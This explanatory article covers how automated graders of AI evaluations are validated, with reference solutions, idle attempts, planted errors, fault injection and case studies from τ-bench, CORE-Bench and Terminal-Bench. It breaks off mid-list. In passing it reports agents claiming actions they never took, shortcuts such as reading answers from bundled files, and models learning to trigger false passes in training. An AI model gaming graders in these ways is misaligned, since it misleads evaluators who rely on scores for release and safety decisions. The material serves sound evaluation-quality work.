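# How automated graders of AI systems are validated: reference solutions, agreement with experts and transcript review

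## What is an automated grader, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An automated grader is the program or model that decides whether an AI system's attempt at a task passed or failed. Developers, governments and academic groups measure AI systems by setting them hundreds or thousands of tasks and reporting the share completed. Few have the staff to read every answer, so software does most of the marking. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatically graded evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

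In an evaluation that uses an automated grader, the score is the number of answers the grader passes. If the grader fails good answers or passes bad ones, the score is wrong. Validating a grader means gathering evidence about whether its verdicts are correct before relying on them.

### One task from start to finish

An AI agent is a language model that works through software tools over many steps. Suppose we tell an agent that the file orders.csv lists a shop's orders for last year, and ask it to compute the mean order value and save it in answer.txt. The instruction, the data file and the criterion for success together make up a task.

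In one attempt at the task, the agent opens the file, writes a short script, runs it, saves the figure 48.37 in answer.txt and reports that it has finished. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt a "trial" and recommends several per task because a model's output varies from run to run. The transcript is the full record of a trial: the messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The harness is the software that prepares the environment, gives the agent the instruction, records the transcript and calls the grader. Here, the grader compares the contents of answer.txt with a stored value, 48.37.

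The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends, which can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the shop example, the agent might write "I have saved the mean" after a save command that failed. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass this attempt, while one that checks for the file would fail it.

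### Code-based graders and model judges

The grader in the example is code-based. The simplest code-based graders check whether the answer exactly matches a stored string. Others run unit tests, which are small programs that call the submitted code and check what it returns. Others use a state check, which inspects the outcome directly, for instance by querying a database. Code-based graders are fast and cheap, and they give the same result every time. Their typical weakness is brittleness. For example, if the agent saves "$48.37", a grader that requires an exact match with "48.37" will mark it wrong.

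A model judge is a language model used as a grader. It reads the answer or the whole transcript, usually with a written rubric (a list of criteria) and sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict. It can recognise that "$48.37" and "48.37" are the same value, and it can mark an essay, which string comparison cannot do. But it may give different verdicts when it reads the same answer twice, and Anthropic says it must be calibrated against human graders to be accurate. Anthropic advises using code where possible and a model where necessary. A task can also have several graders, with a rule that the answer must pass all of them or that their weighted total must reach a threshold.

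*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows both weaknesses on mathematics answers. A strict checking script rejected the correct formula f(x) = 2x because it was inside a formatting command that draws a box around it. OpenAI's model o3, acting as judge, accepted the formula but also gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of graders whose verdicts are used to train AI systems. When rule-based graders passed a mathematics answer, it was right at least 99% of the time. But they recognised only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and between 35% and 58% on general science questions. One study compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, whereas the model judge rejected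 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of incorrect ones.

Unit tests are also code, but they tend to be too lenient, since a program can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong on inputs that nobody tried. Every family of graders has exceptions. Tests written by a language model mostly rejected good code, and one learned scoring model passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what the grader checks and who built it than on its family. Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and they compare the direction of errors rather than their size because the studies' set-ups differ so much. A grader's family is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look first for errors, but it doesn't replace measuring them.

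### Right and wrong verdicts in a two-by-two table

An answer is either valid or invalid, and the grader either passes or fails it, which gives four combinations. The counts below are invented and cover 100 attempts at tasks like the one above, of which 60 are valid.

| | Valid answers (60) | Invalid answers (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 54 correct passes | 8 false passes |
| Grader fails | 6 false fails | 32 correct fails |

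A false fail is a valid answer that the grader rejects, such as "$48.37" when the grader requires an exact match with "48.37". A false pass is an invalid answer that the grader accepts. Suppose the agent should exclude the shop's cancelled orders but includes them and saves 47.90. A grader that accepts answers within 1% of 48.37 would pass this one.

Two rates summarise the table, one for each column. Sensitivity is the share of valid answers that the grader passes, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of invalid answers that it fails, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) writes them as q₁ and q₀, so the false-fail rate is 1 − q₁ and the false-pass rate is 1 − q₀. Neither a single accuracy figure (86% in this example) nor the score shows whether the grader's errors are mostly false passes or false fails. The grader reports 62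 passes against a true 60, although 14 of its verdicts are wrong.

Precision, which many papers report in place of specificity, is the share of the grader's passes that are valid, here 54 out of 62, or 87%. It depends on how many of the attempts were valid. If a weaker system produced only 10 valid answers in 100, the same grader, with the same error rates, would pass 9 of them and 18 of the 90 invalid ones, and the grader's precision would drop to 33%.

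Filling in the columns requires an independent source of truth, usually a human label, meaning the verdict of a qualified person. It also requires every answer to fit one column or the other, and some don't. Anthropic describes an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt failed the task as written but gave the user a better result than the expected solution. An answer like this, which the criteria don't clearly settle, is an edge case, and forcing it into either column makes the rates look more certain than they are.

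Papers define a "positive" differently, so readers need to check which definition each one uses. The table comes from medicine, where the positive is the disease. *Biostatistics* gives the example of a blood-sugar test that came out positive for 56 of 70 diabetic patients, a sensitivity of 80%, and negative for 461 of 510 presumably healthy people, a specificity of 90%. Gupta and Joshi count a passed answer as the positive, so their "false positive" is a false pass. Software testing often does the reverse. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failed test that the checker reports as passed, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) also counts a failing test as the positive.

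Sensitivity has another meaning in audits of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the share of flawed transcripts that their detection tool caught. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that reversing the positive and negative labels swaps sensitivity and specificity but turns precision into a different quantity. A reader can therefore convert sensitivity and specificity from one convention to the other, but can't convert precision alone.

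### Instructions, environment and grading logic

A grader's verdict can be wrong or meaningless because of a fault outside the grader's own code. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of a task by whether they lie in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation.

Faulty instructions leave out something the grader requires. In one example, the prompt is to sort some records, but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that the prompt never names. In the shop task, the instruction doesn't specify whether to include cancelled orders, so two careful analysts could save different means. Instructions can also omit requirements such as units or precision, which Mohl and colleagues call "answer format ambiguity", and this can cause a correct solution to fail.

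The environment is at fault when it prevents the agent from following the instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt that tells the agent to read a project's history with the program git, in a container where git is not installed. Similarly, if the agent's copy of orders.csv were cut off halfway, the agent would compute the mean of only the data it had. The grader would correctly find that the number differs from 48.37, but we would learn nothing about the agent from the fail.

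The term "grader error" usually brings to mind faults in the grading logic, such as a wrong stored answer, an overly strict comparison, or tests that check too little. In one example from the audit, a test compares a program's output with a fixed string that ends in a line break, so it fails a working program that omits the line break.

These sources of error overlap in practice. Anthropic reports that tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, sometimes required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. This could be classed as a fault in the instructions or in the tests, and fixing either would be enough. Any such fault counts as a task defect if it makes the verdict uninformative about the system tested.

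The part of a benchmark where faults are most common seems to depend on the kind of task. Wang and colleagues had a model audit 168 benchmarks, and it flagged a major issue in about a quarter of the tasks. In mathematics, where the answer is often a single number, 65% of the major issues were in the instructions. In safety and document retrieval, where grading often relies on model judges and rubrics, more than half of the issues were in the evaluation. The auditing model read the task files without running the tasks, so it probably undercounted faults that appear only at run time.

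### The oracle problem

Software engineers met this difficulty long before language models. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". To judge that result, the oracle needs the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, and this rule has to come from outside the function. The leap-year rule is easy to find, but for most real programs nobody has written down the right outputs in advance.

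Barr and colleagues state the two ideals formally. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) that a is truly correct. An oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out false passes, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false fails. They note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. For example, cutting the shop grader's tolerance from 1% to 0.01% makes it fail the wrong answer 47.90, but also makes it fail 48.4, the correct mean rounded to one decimal, even though the instruction did not forbid rounding.

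Model judges have the same problem. Mughal and Bilal distinguish how an oracle computes its verdict from the authority on which the verdict rests. The term "model judge" describes only how the verdict is computed. The authority may be a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what the model learned in training. In the last case, someone defending a disputed verdict has little to cite.

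Chen (2026) also points out, in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, that AI test runs rely on the grader without testing it. A wrong verdict looks the same as a right one in the results file. Chen found such a fault while running agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests by changing a database. To establish the correct final state, the benchmark's grader resets the database, replays the reference solution (a known working answer) and leaves the database in the resulting state. Chen's own harness scored each attempt afterwards, so it checked the reference solution's database instead of the agent's. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye therefore passed the database check.

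Nothing crashed, and the success rate over 4,320 attempts appeared to be 94.3%. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The benchmark's software was unaffected because it used the grader's verdict without reading the database again. The fault arose from joining two pieces of code that each worked as intended, and such a fault is hard to find by reading either piece alone.

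### What rests on the verdicts, and how evaluators check them

Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that measurements of this kind feed directly into capability assessments and release decisions. Developers' safety policies also set thresholds of dangerous capability above which stricter safeguards apply, and evaluation scores are part of the evidence on whether a model has crossed one. For these thresholds, a false fail is more worrying than a false pass because it makes a model look less capable than it is. On a public leaderboard, either error can change the ranking, since a false pass raises a system's score and a false fail lowers it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

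Graders also affect how models learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several answers to a problem, a grader marks them, and training makes the passed answers more likely, including wrong answers that the grader passed. According to Gupta and Joshi, random grading errors mostly slow learning, while a false pass that the model can learn to trigger may halt or even reverse its progress.

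Evaluators can check a grader in several ways. They can run a known-answer test, which means giving the grader answers whose correct verdicts are already known, starting with the reference solution. They can rewrite a right answer in other valid forms and see whether it still passes. They can compare the grader's verdicts with human labels, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing on a representative sample. They can also read transcripts of attempts that failed, as OpenAI did in its audits of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and of attempts that passed. These checks are not yet routine. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that ran until March 2026, the US standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Anthropic's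 own rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the evaluation and read some of the transcripts.

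## What does running a reference solution through the grader prove?

Coding benchmarks usually call the reference solution the gold patch, and some other benchmarks call it the oracle solution. For the shop task, it would be a short script that reads orders.csv, computes the mean and writes 48.37 to answer.txt. A pass shows that one sequence of steps, in this environment and on this day, ends in a state that the grader accepts. A grader that passed everything would also pass the reference solution. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, but it slightly overstates the case when it says that this proves the task is solvable and verifies that the graders are correctly configured.

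Evaluators therefore run several known-answer tests. For the shop task, they could be:

| What the evaluator submits | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken environment, a wrong stored answer, or tests that no answer can satisfy |
| An attempt that does nothing | Fail | A grader that always passes, or a starting state that already satisfies it, such as an answer.txt left over from the author's own trial |
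| A closing message that reports 48.37, with no file saved | Fail | A grader that relies on claims instead of the outcome |
| "48.370" in place of "48.37" | Pass | A comparison that is too strict |
| The reference solution with cancelled orders wrongly included, which saves 47.90 | Fail | A tolerance that is too wide, or tests that check too little |
| Any finished attempt, graded twice | The same verdict both times, with answer.txt unchanged | A grader that alters what it grades, or a verdict that depends partly on chance |

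### The reference solution and the idle attempt

The first two tests belong together because one catches a grader that fails everything and the other catches a grader that passes everything. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to writing tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, requires both.

The idle attempt has exposed serious faults in graders. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that agents that do nothing pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because the grader accepts empty responses. It is easy to build a task with this problem. If the agent should refuse a customer's request, the database should stay unchanged, so a grader that checks only the database will pass both an agent that politely refuses and one that does nothing.

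Rana and Ivanov say such faults arise because different people, or the same person on different days, write the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the grader, which end up describing slightly different tasks. Anchor generates all four from a single specification. A domain expert describes a business workflow, and an engineer turns it into constraints and an objective, such as meeting every delivery deadline at the lowest cost. A solver then either rejects the problem as infeasible or finds a provably optimal plan, and a program generates the four parts of the task from the result. Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to produce ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the business software Odoo.

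On all 300 tasks, the reference solution received full marks and an agent that did nothing scored zero. Rana and Ivanov also used a language model to check the parts of each task for contradictions. Finally, they looked for attempts that satisfied every constraint yet beat the solver's proven optimum, which would mean a mistake in the specification or a hole in the grader. They found none among the 16,159 attempts by AI agents.

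The perfect record is weaker evidence than it would be for tasks written by hand, because the grader and the reference solution come from the same specification. If the expert forgot a business rule, both will omit it and the solution will still pass. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge this. Their 300 passes mainly show that the database, solution and grader generated from a specification fit together inside Odoo. The tasks also come from only 29 workflow patterns, so a single sound pattern accounts for about ten of the passes.

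### Claims without work, and alternative answers

A grader that relies on a system's messages can credit an agent for an action that never happened. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a clear case in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated health-record system. When an agent submits a new record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark writes the record. The grader uses this reply as its evidence that the record was written.

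Of the 150 tasks that call for a change to the records, the grader marks 60 from the transcript alone. For the other 90 it also consults the live records, but it still relies on the transcript for evidence of the write and never reads a new record back. The success rate on these tasks therefore measures whether the agent sent the right request, not whether the records were correctly updated. That may be a reasonable thing to measure, and the MedAgentBench paper discloses the simplification, although the agent gets no indication of it.

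The fourth test in the table checks for the opposite error. An evaluator changes the form of the right answer in a way the task allows and confirms that it still passes. ERP-Bench allows much more than spelling differences. Suppose two customers each order 10 units, the warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent may choose either supplier and give the stock to either customer, and the grader accepts any final state that meets the constraints at the certified minimum cost. An alternative answer tests only the variation it contains, so the test's usefulness depends on how well the evaluator anticipates what agents will do.

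### A reference solution with one planted error

Empty and perfect answers are both easy to grade, but most real attempts fall somewhere between them. An evaluator can test how the grader handles such attempts by introducing one error into a reference solution. Software engineers do much the same in mutation testing, where they insert a fault into a program to see whether its tests detect it.

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, applied the idea to every criterion that their model judge marks. In their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. Fixed rules check 20 of the 129 criteria, including whether the final figures are right. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol marks the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear.

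For each of the 109 criteria, the team adapted a reference solution into a clean example that plainly met the criterion. The task's author then planted a violation in a second example that was unambiguous but not trivial to spot. The judge graded all 218 examples three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were correct. It wrongly flagged a violation in 1 of its 327 verdicts on clean examples and missed the planted violation in 11 of its 327 verdicts on faulty ones. (The paper counts a violation as the positive, so its "false negative" is a false pass in the terms used here.) The 12 errors fell on 11 different examples, and the judge got none of those examples wrong all three times, so the errors look more like occasional mistakes than evidence of criteria the judge can't apply.

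Poeltl and colleagues then compared 1,152 of the judge's verdicts with verdicts from experts. The experts had the reference solution beside them as they marked 12 attempts by four agents on every applicable criterion.

| | Planted examples | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Correct | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Satisfied criteria wrongly flagged | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| Violations missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |

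Accuracy barely changed on the real attempts, but the judge missed violations more than three times as often. The published rates imply that these attempts contained about 220 violations and that the judge missed about 25 of them. The misses had little effect on accuracy because agents satisfied most of the criteria. The most likely explanation for the higher miss rate is that the planted violations were easier to find, since the authors had chosen clear ones. If so, tests with planted errors underestimate how many errors a grader will miss in use. The 11.1% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 workbooks.

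Small error rates also add up when a rubric is long. The judge can give 109 verdicts on a perfect workbook, each with a 1.82% chance of a wrong flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong flags is 0.9818¹⁰⁹, or about 13.5%. Requiring zero flags would therefore fail most perfect workbooks. Poeltl and colleagues tolerate between one and three violations at each of four levels of importance, though the final figures must be right. By their calculation, a perfect workbook then passes 94.6% of the time. Some workbooks with real faults also pass, and the team describes its pass rates as upper bounds.

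### Grading the same attempt twice

A model judge's verdicts normally vary somewhat when it grades the same attempt again, and repeated grading shows how much. Poeltl and colleagues had a judge mark 90 attempts three times each. It gave the same verdict all three times on 90.0% of the individual criteria, and the overall pass-or-fail result differed in only 1.5% of pairs of gradings.

A code-based grader that compares two databases should never change its mind. If it does, the first grading has probably altered something that the second one reads. The fault in Chen's τ-bench runs was of this kind, and it arose in five steps:

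1. The agent changes the database through its tools and ends the conversation.
2. The grader computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint, of the database as the agent left it.
3. It resets the database, replays the reference solution and computes a hash of the result.
4. It compares the two hashes and returns a correct verdict, but it doesn't put the agent's database back.
5. Chen's harness scores the attempt separately after the session has ended, so it reads the database a second time. It finds the reference solution's work there, which naturally matches the expected state, and records a pass.

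τ-bench's own runner stops at step 4, so the fault doesn't affect it, and Chen makes no claim that the runner inflates scores.

Chen corrected the scores by replaying the recorded tool calls, because the provider offered no way to reproduce a model's output and the 4,320 attempts therefore couldn't be rerun exactly. The replay matched all 33,402 recorded tool results, which is good evidence that it was faithful. The pass rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 attempts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass.

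The faulty scores would have misled even an evaluator who used them only to compare agents. The four agents' scores fell by between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus moved into first place with 73.1%, although its lead over the next agent is too small to show which is better.

Running the reference solution through the grader would not have revealed this fault, because a harness that compares the reference solution's state with itself passes every attempt, including the reference solution. Chen suggests two checks that would have caught the fault without a person or a model. The first is to score a finished attempt twice and require the same verdict. The second is to confirm after the session that the database still holds what the agent left.

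### Planting faults in the grader

An evaluator can also test whether a set of checks would detect a faulty grader. Chen did this with fault injection, damaging a grader on purpose and running eight checks on each damaged version.

Five of the checks are invariants, meaning properties that must hold whatever the task:

- Calling the grader doesn't change the state it grades.
- Two calls on the same attempt give the same verdict and leave the same state.
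- The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the harness scores the attempts.
- If the grader crashes partway through, it restores the state and reports the error.
- After the session ends, the environment still holds what the agent left, with no actions added.

The other three are controls whose correct grades are known in advance. The grader must pass the reference solution and accept an alternative spelling of a required output where one is allowed. It must fail an attempt that does nothing, and one that states the required outputs without making the required changes.

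Chen injected seven kinds of defect into graders. In three, the grader mishandled state: it never restored the database, restored it only when nothing went wrong, or restored it but lost the record of the agent's actions. In the other four, the grader gave verdicts that depended on scoring order, passed every attempt, ignored the database, or matched output text too strictly. Chen tried 21 variants of these defects on each of three targets: τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain. In 57 of the 63 combinations, a separate probe confirmed that the damaged grader behaved differently from the sound one. The checks caught 54 of those 57 and raised no alarm on the repaired grader.

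The three misses were the same variant on each target, a grader that suppresses its own errors. The crash check detected no crash and returned "not applicable". Other test suites could easily have this weakness, since the defect hides the crashes that would trigger the check.

Chen also counted the combinations in which only one check detected the defect. That check was the idle-attempt control in 15 combinations, the order check in 9, the crash check in 6 and the alternative-spelling control in 5. It was never the reference-solution control, partly because none of the seven classes of defect was a wrong stored answer or a broken environment, the faults a reference solution is best suited to finding. Chen wrote all the defects, and cautions that 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown ones.

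The approach also requires that an outside harness can get a known right answer from the benchmark to submit to the grader. Chen tried the checks on a second, independently built benchmark but had to give up because its software creates the reference end state only inside its own run loop.

### What a single reference solution leaves untested

A task usually has many valid solutions, and capable agents use them. *TerminalWorld* (2026) built command-line tasks from recordings of people at work and compared agents' commands with those in the recordings. The median overlap was 21.4%. A grader checked only against the human's solution would be untested on most of what the agents did.

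This matters because authors often write the tests while looking at their own solution. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on more than a year of contributing to and reviewing Terminal-Bench, and reports often seeing tests so closely tied to the reference solution that any other correct approach would fail. The reference solution passes such tests by construction. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct code, even though every task in that benchmark has a reference solution, called a gold patch.

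A reference solution can also pass when the instruction is unfair. Suppose the person who wrote the shop task knows that cancelled orders don't count and writes a script that filters them out. The script passes, but nobody could tell from the instruction alone that the filter is needed. Bercovich looks for this in review, and treats it as a warning sign when a solution goes straight to the answer without first running commands that would reveal the problem to someone who didn't already know it. A pass therefore shows only that the task can be solved by the person who wrote it, which is less than Anthropic's guidance suggests.

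Running a reference solution also misses faults that the solution never triggers. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents for a phone company can top up the data on a customer's line. The tool's documentation requires the line to be active, but the code that should enforce this is switched off, so the tool also tops up suspended lines and bills for the data. Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed a sample of reference solutions and did not detect the fault, because none of the benchmark's reference solutions tops up an inactive line.

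They then altered the 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool, suspending the line just before the top-up and resuming it afterwards. The benchmark's grader gave all of them full marks. When they repaired the tool so that it rejected the top-up, the grader failed all 1,120. They designed the altered solutions to expose the defect, so the result shows that the grader can miss it but doesn't measure how often an agent would run into it.

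Even a reference solution needs more than one run when the task involves chance. Bercovich wrote a task in which the agent trains a model of word meanings, and tested the result with the analogy "queen − woman + man = king". Over 25 runs, "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th. A test that required it in the top ten would have passed some of those runs and failed others, even though the quality of the work was the same.

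### A second solution, and how Terminal-Bench reviews tasks

A second solution is most useful when its author has seen the instruction but not the tests or the first solution. If it passes, the instruction probably contains what the tests require, and the tests don't depend on the choices that differ between the two solutions. If it fails, someone has to work out whether the solution, the instruction or the tests are at fault. Anthropic's standard for a good task is similar in that two experts should independently reach the same verdict and be able to pass the task themselves.

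Testing a grader with a second valid solution is a good way to detect that it rejects many valid solutions, but a poor way to detect that it rejects a few rare ones. If the grader wrongly rejects half of all valid solutions, one more drawn at random has a 50% chance of exposing the fault, and four have a 94% chance. If it rejects only one in ten, it takes 22 solutions to reach a 90% chance. These figures are optimistic because people with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways, so their solutions aren't random draws.

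Agents' attempts can supply further solutions with little extra work. Bercovich suggests that when an agent fails a task for unclear reasons, the reviewer turn its log into an alternative solution script and step through it inside the container. The reviewer can then see where the attempt goes wrong and judge whether the test should have rejected it.

Every Terminal-Bench task includes a reference solution. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 as an instruction, a container, a set of tests and an oracle solution that demonstrates "a valid approach". Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, includes an "Oracle agent" that uses no language model. It copies the solution folder into the container and runs the script in it, and then the usual tests grade the result. Harbor's task format makes the solution optional,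 but a task without one can't be checked this way.

In addition to the automated checks, human reviewers read the solution script for hidden knowledge, run it, inspect the container and watch agents fail. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench set the standard that "a solution passes if and only if it correctly completes the task". The reference solution is only one of the attempts that should pass under this standard, and the idle attempt is only one of those that should fail.

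The benchmark's history shows how much these checks can miss. One task in the first version asked for a YouTube video, and Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that a solution might work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. The maintainers released version 2.0 after what they called substantial manual and model-assisted verification. Six months later, in the notes to version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) listed nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed since release. Another eight had too few computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently, either the reference solution or one that a leading model had found. Other tasks were misspecified. Most of the agents the maintainers retested scored higher on the corrected version, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

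## How can a grader accept every valid answer without accepting wrong ones?

A grader's author must decide in advance which differences from the stored answer matter. Known-answer tests cover only the differences the author thought of, and agents produce many more. Loosening the grader to accept another valid form usually makes it accept some wrong answers too, so it helps to know which wrong answers would pass before choosing how to change the grader.

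### Kinds of valid variation

Most of the examples in the table come from the shop task, where the correct mean is 48.37.

| What varies | Valid answer a strict grader may reject | Usual remedy | Wrong answer the remedy can let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | "$48.37" | Normalisation: strip symbols and spaces, then compare as numbers | "€48.37", if the shop trades in dollars |
| Precision | 48.4 | A tolerance | 47.90, if the tolerance is 1% |
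| Units | 4837 cents | Accept either scale | 4837 dollars, from an agent that lost the decimal point |
| Mathematical form | x(x + 1) for x² + x | An equivalence check by algebra software | x² + x, if the task was to factorise it |
| Wording | "the UK" for "United Kingdom" | A set of accepted answers, or a model judge | "England", if the judge is lenient |
| File name or location | mean.txt in place of answer.txt | Search several places, or state the path in the instruction | A leftover file that contains 48.37, if the grader searches |
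| Order | The same three products in another order | Sort both lists before comparing them | A wrong ranking, if the order was part of the question |
| Method | A spreadsheet formula in place of a script | Check only the outcome | 48.37 copied from an old report |
| A better result | A delivery plan cheaper than the author's | Check the constraints and accept any cost up to the author's | A plan that is cheap because it breaks a rule nobody wrote down |

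An author can often choose a tolerance by first working out the likely wrong answers. In the shop task, the stored value is 48.37. The rounded answer, 48.4, differs from it by 0.06%, while 47.90, the result of including cancelled orders, differs by 0.97%. A tolerance of 0.1% therefore accepts the rounded answer and rejects the mistake. It will fail only if another plausible mistake gives a result within 0.1% of 48.37.

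Clarifying the instructions is the only remedy that doesn't make the grader less strict. If we tell the agent to save the mean in answer.txt to two decimal places, a strict check becomes fair. But the task then also tests whether the agent follows formatting instructions, and on some tasks a precise instruction reveals part of the solution.

Some false fails can be fixed without making the grader accept wrong answers. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score, while the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that stopped at the target as instructed failed, while models that ignored the instruction and kept optimising did better. Changing "more than" to "at least" in such a grader would let it accept the valid answers and no wrong ones.

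### Why CORE-Bench rejected 96.12

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. Anthropic reports that the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…" and that some tasks were ambiguous. It says Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to these problems and a change of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its cycle of actions.

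Better grading explains only part of the rise. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025), the original account by one of the benchmark's leaderboard maintainers, reports the score after each step. The task counts come from the percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

| Scaffold | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own | Original | 42.2% (19 of 45) |
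| Claude Code | Original | 77.8% (35 of 45) |
| Claude Code | Eight tasks regraded by hand, one removed | 95.5% (42 of 44) |

About 36 of the 53 percentage points came with the new scaffold, and about 18 with the regrading and the removal together. (Eight regraded tasks added to 35 would make 43, so one of the nine affected tasks must already have counted as a pass.) This split depends on the order of the steps. The leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for the Claude Code run, and if some of CORE-Agent's failures were also grading errors, the scaffold accounts for less of the gain.

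The numerical false fails occurred because the grader allowed for random variation between runs but not for rounding. The benchmark's developers ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. For three runs, the usual formula is the mean ± 4.97s, where s is the standard deviation of the results. Runs of 96.09, 96.12 and 96.15 have an s of 0.03, so the grader would accept anything from 95.97 to 96.27. But if the code gives 96.124991 every time, s is zero and the grader accepts only that exact value, so it rejects an answer rounded to 96.12.

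The same formula can accept far too wide a range when the results are noisy. Runs of 90, 96 and 99 would make anything from about 72 to 118 acceptable. A grader that uses this formula needs a minimum width for the range, such as half a unit in the last decimal place the agent reports, so that 96.12 passes. It also needs to require a minimum number of decimals, or "96" would pass as well.

Other false fails came from questions that allowed more than one reasonable reading. Kapoor also says that Opus 4.5 with Claude Code often solved a task correctly but with a slightly different technique from the one the developers expected. The team removed the ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, so few attempts got far enough to expose these problems.

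The regrading that Kapoor describes only changed fails to passes. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the logs of strong agents for both wrong fails and wrong passes. They found 15 tasks with errors such as wrong stored answers or faulty grading, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as being able to read the answer in a file that came with the paper. Some of the passes counted in the 95.5% may therefore not have been reproductions.

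On the corrected set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The gap on the old set was 16 tasks, which suggests that faulty tasks and grading had exaggerated the scaffold's effect. This evidence is weak because the two sets contain different tasks and the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code. The newer Opus 4.6 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 100% compared with 92.3% in Claude Code. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated.

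### Finding the answer in a long output

CORE-Bench's grader at least knew which number to check. Many agents bury the answer among code, tables and commentary, and the grader has to find it first. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, studied this problem with LAMBDA, a data-analysis agent that ends each turn with suggestions for next steps. They gave it 153 questions from the benchmark QRData, each with one number as its answer. The default grader in the software they used treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers, so they built and compared three of their own:

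- A strict grader with a last-number rule takes the last number in the output and accepts it within 2% of the stored answer.
- A strict grader with keyword search looks for the part of the output that shares most words with the question or contains a phrase such as "the answer is". It takes the numbers there and compares the one nearest the stored answer, again within 2%.
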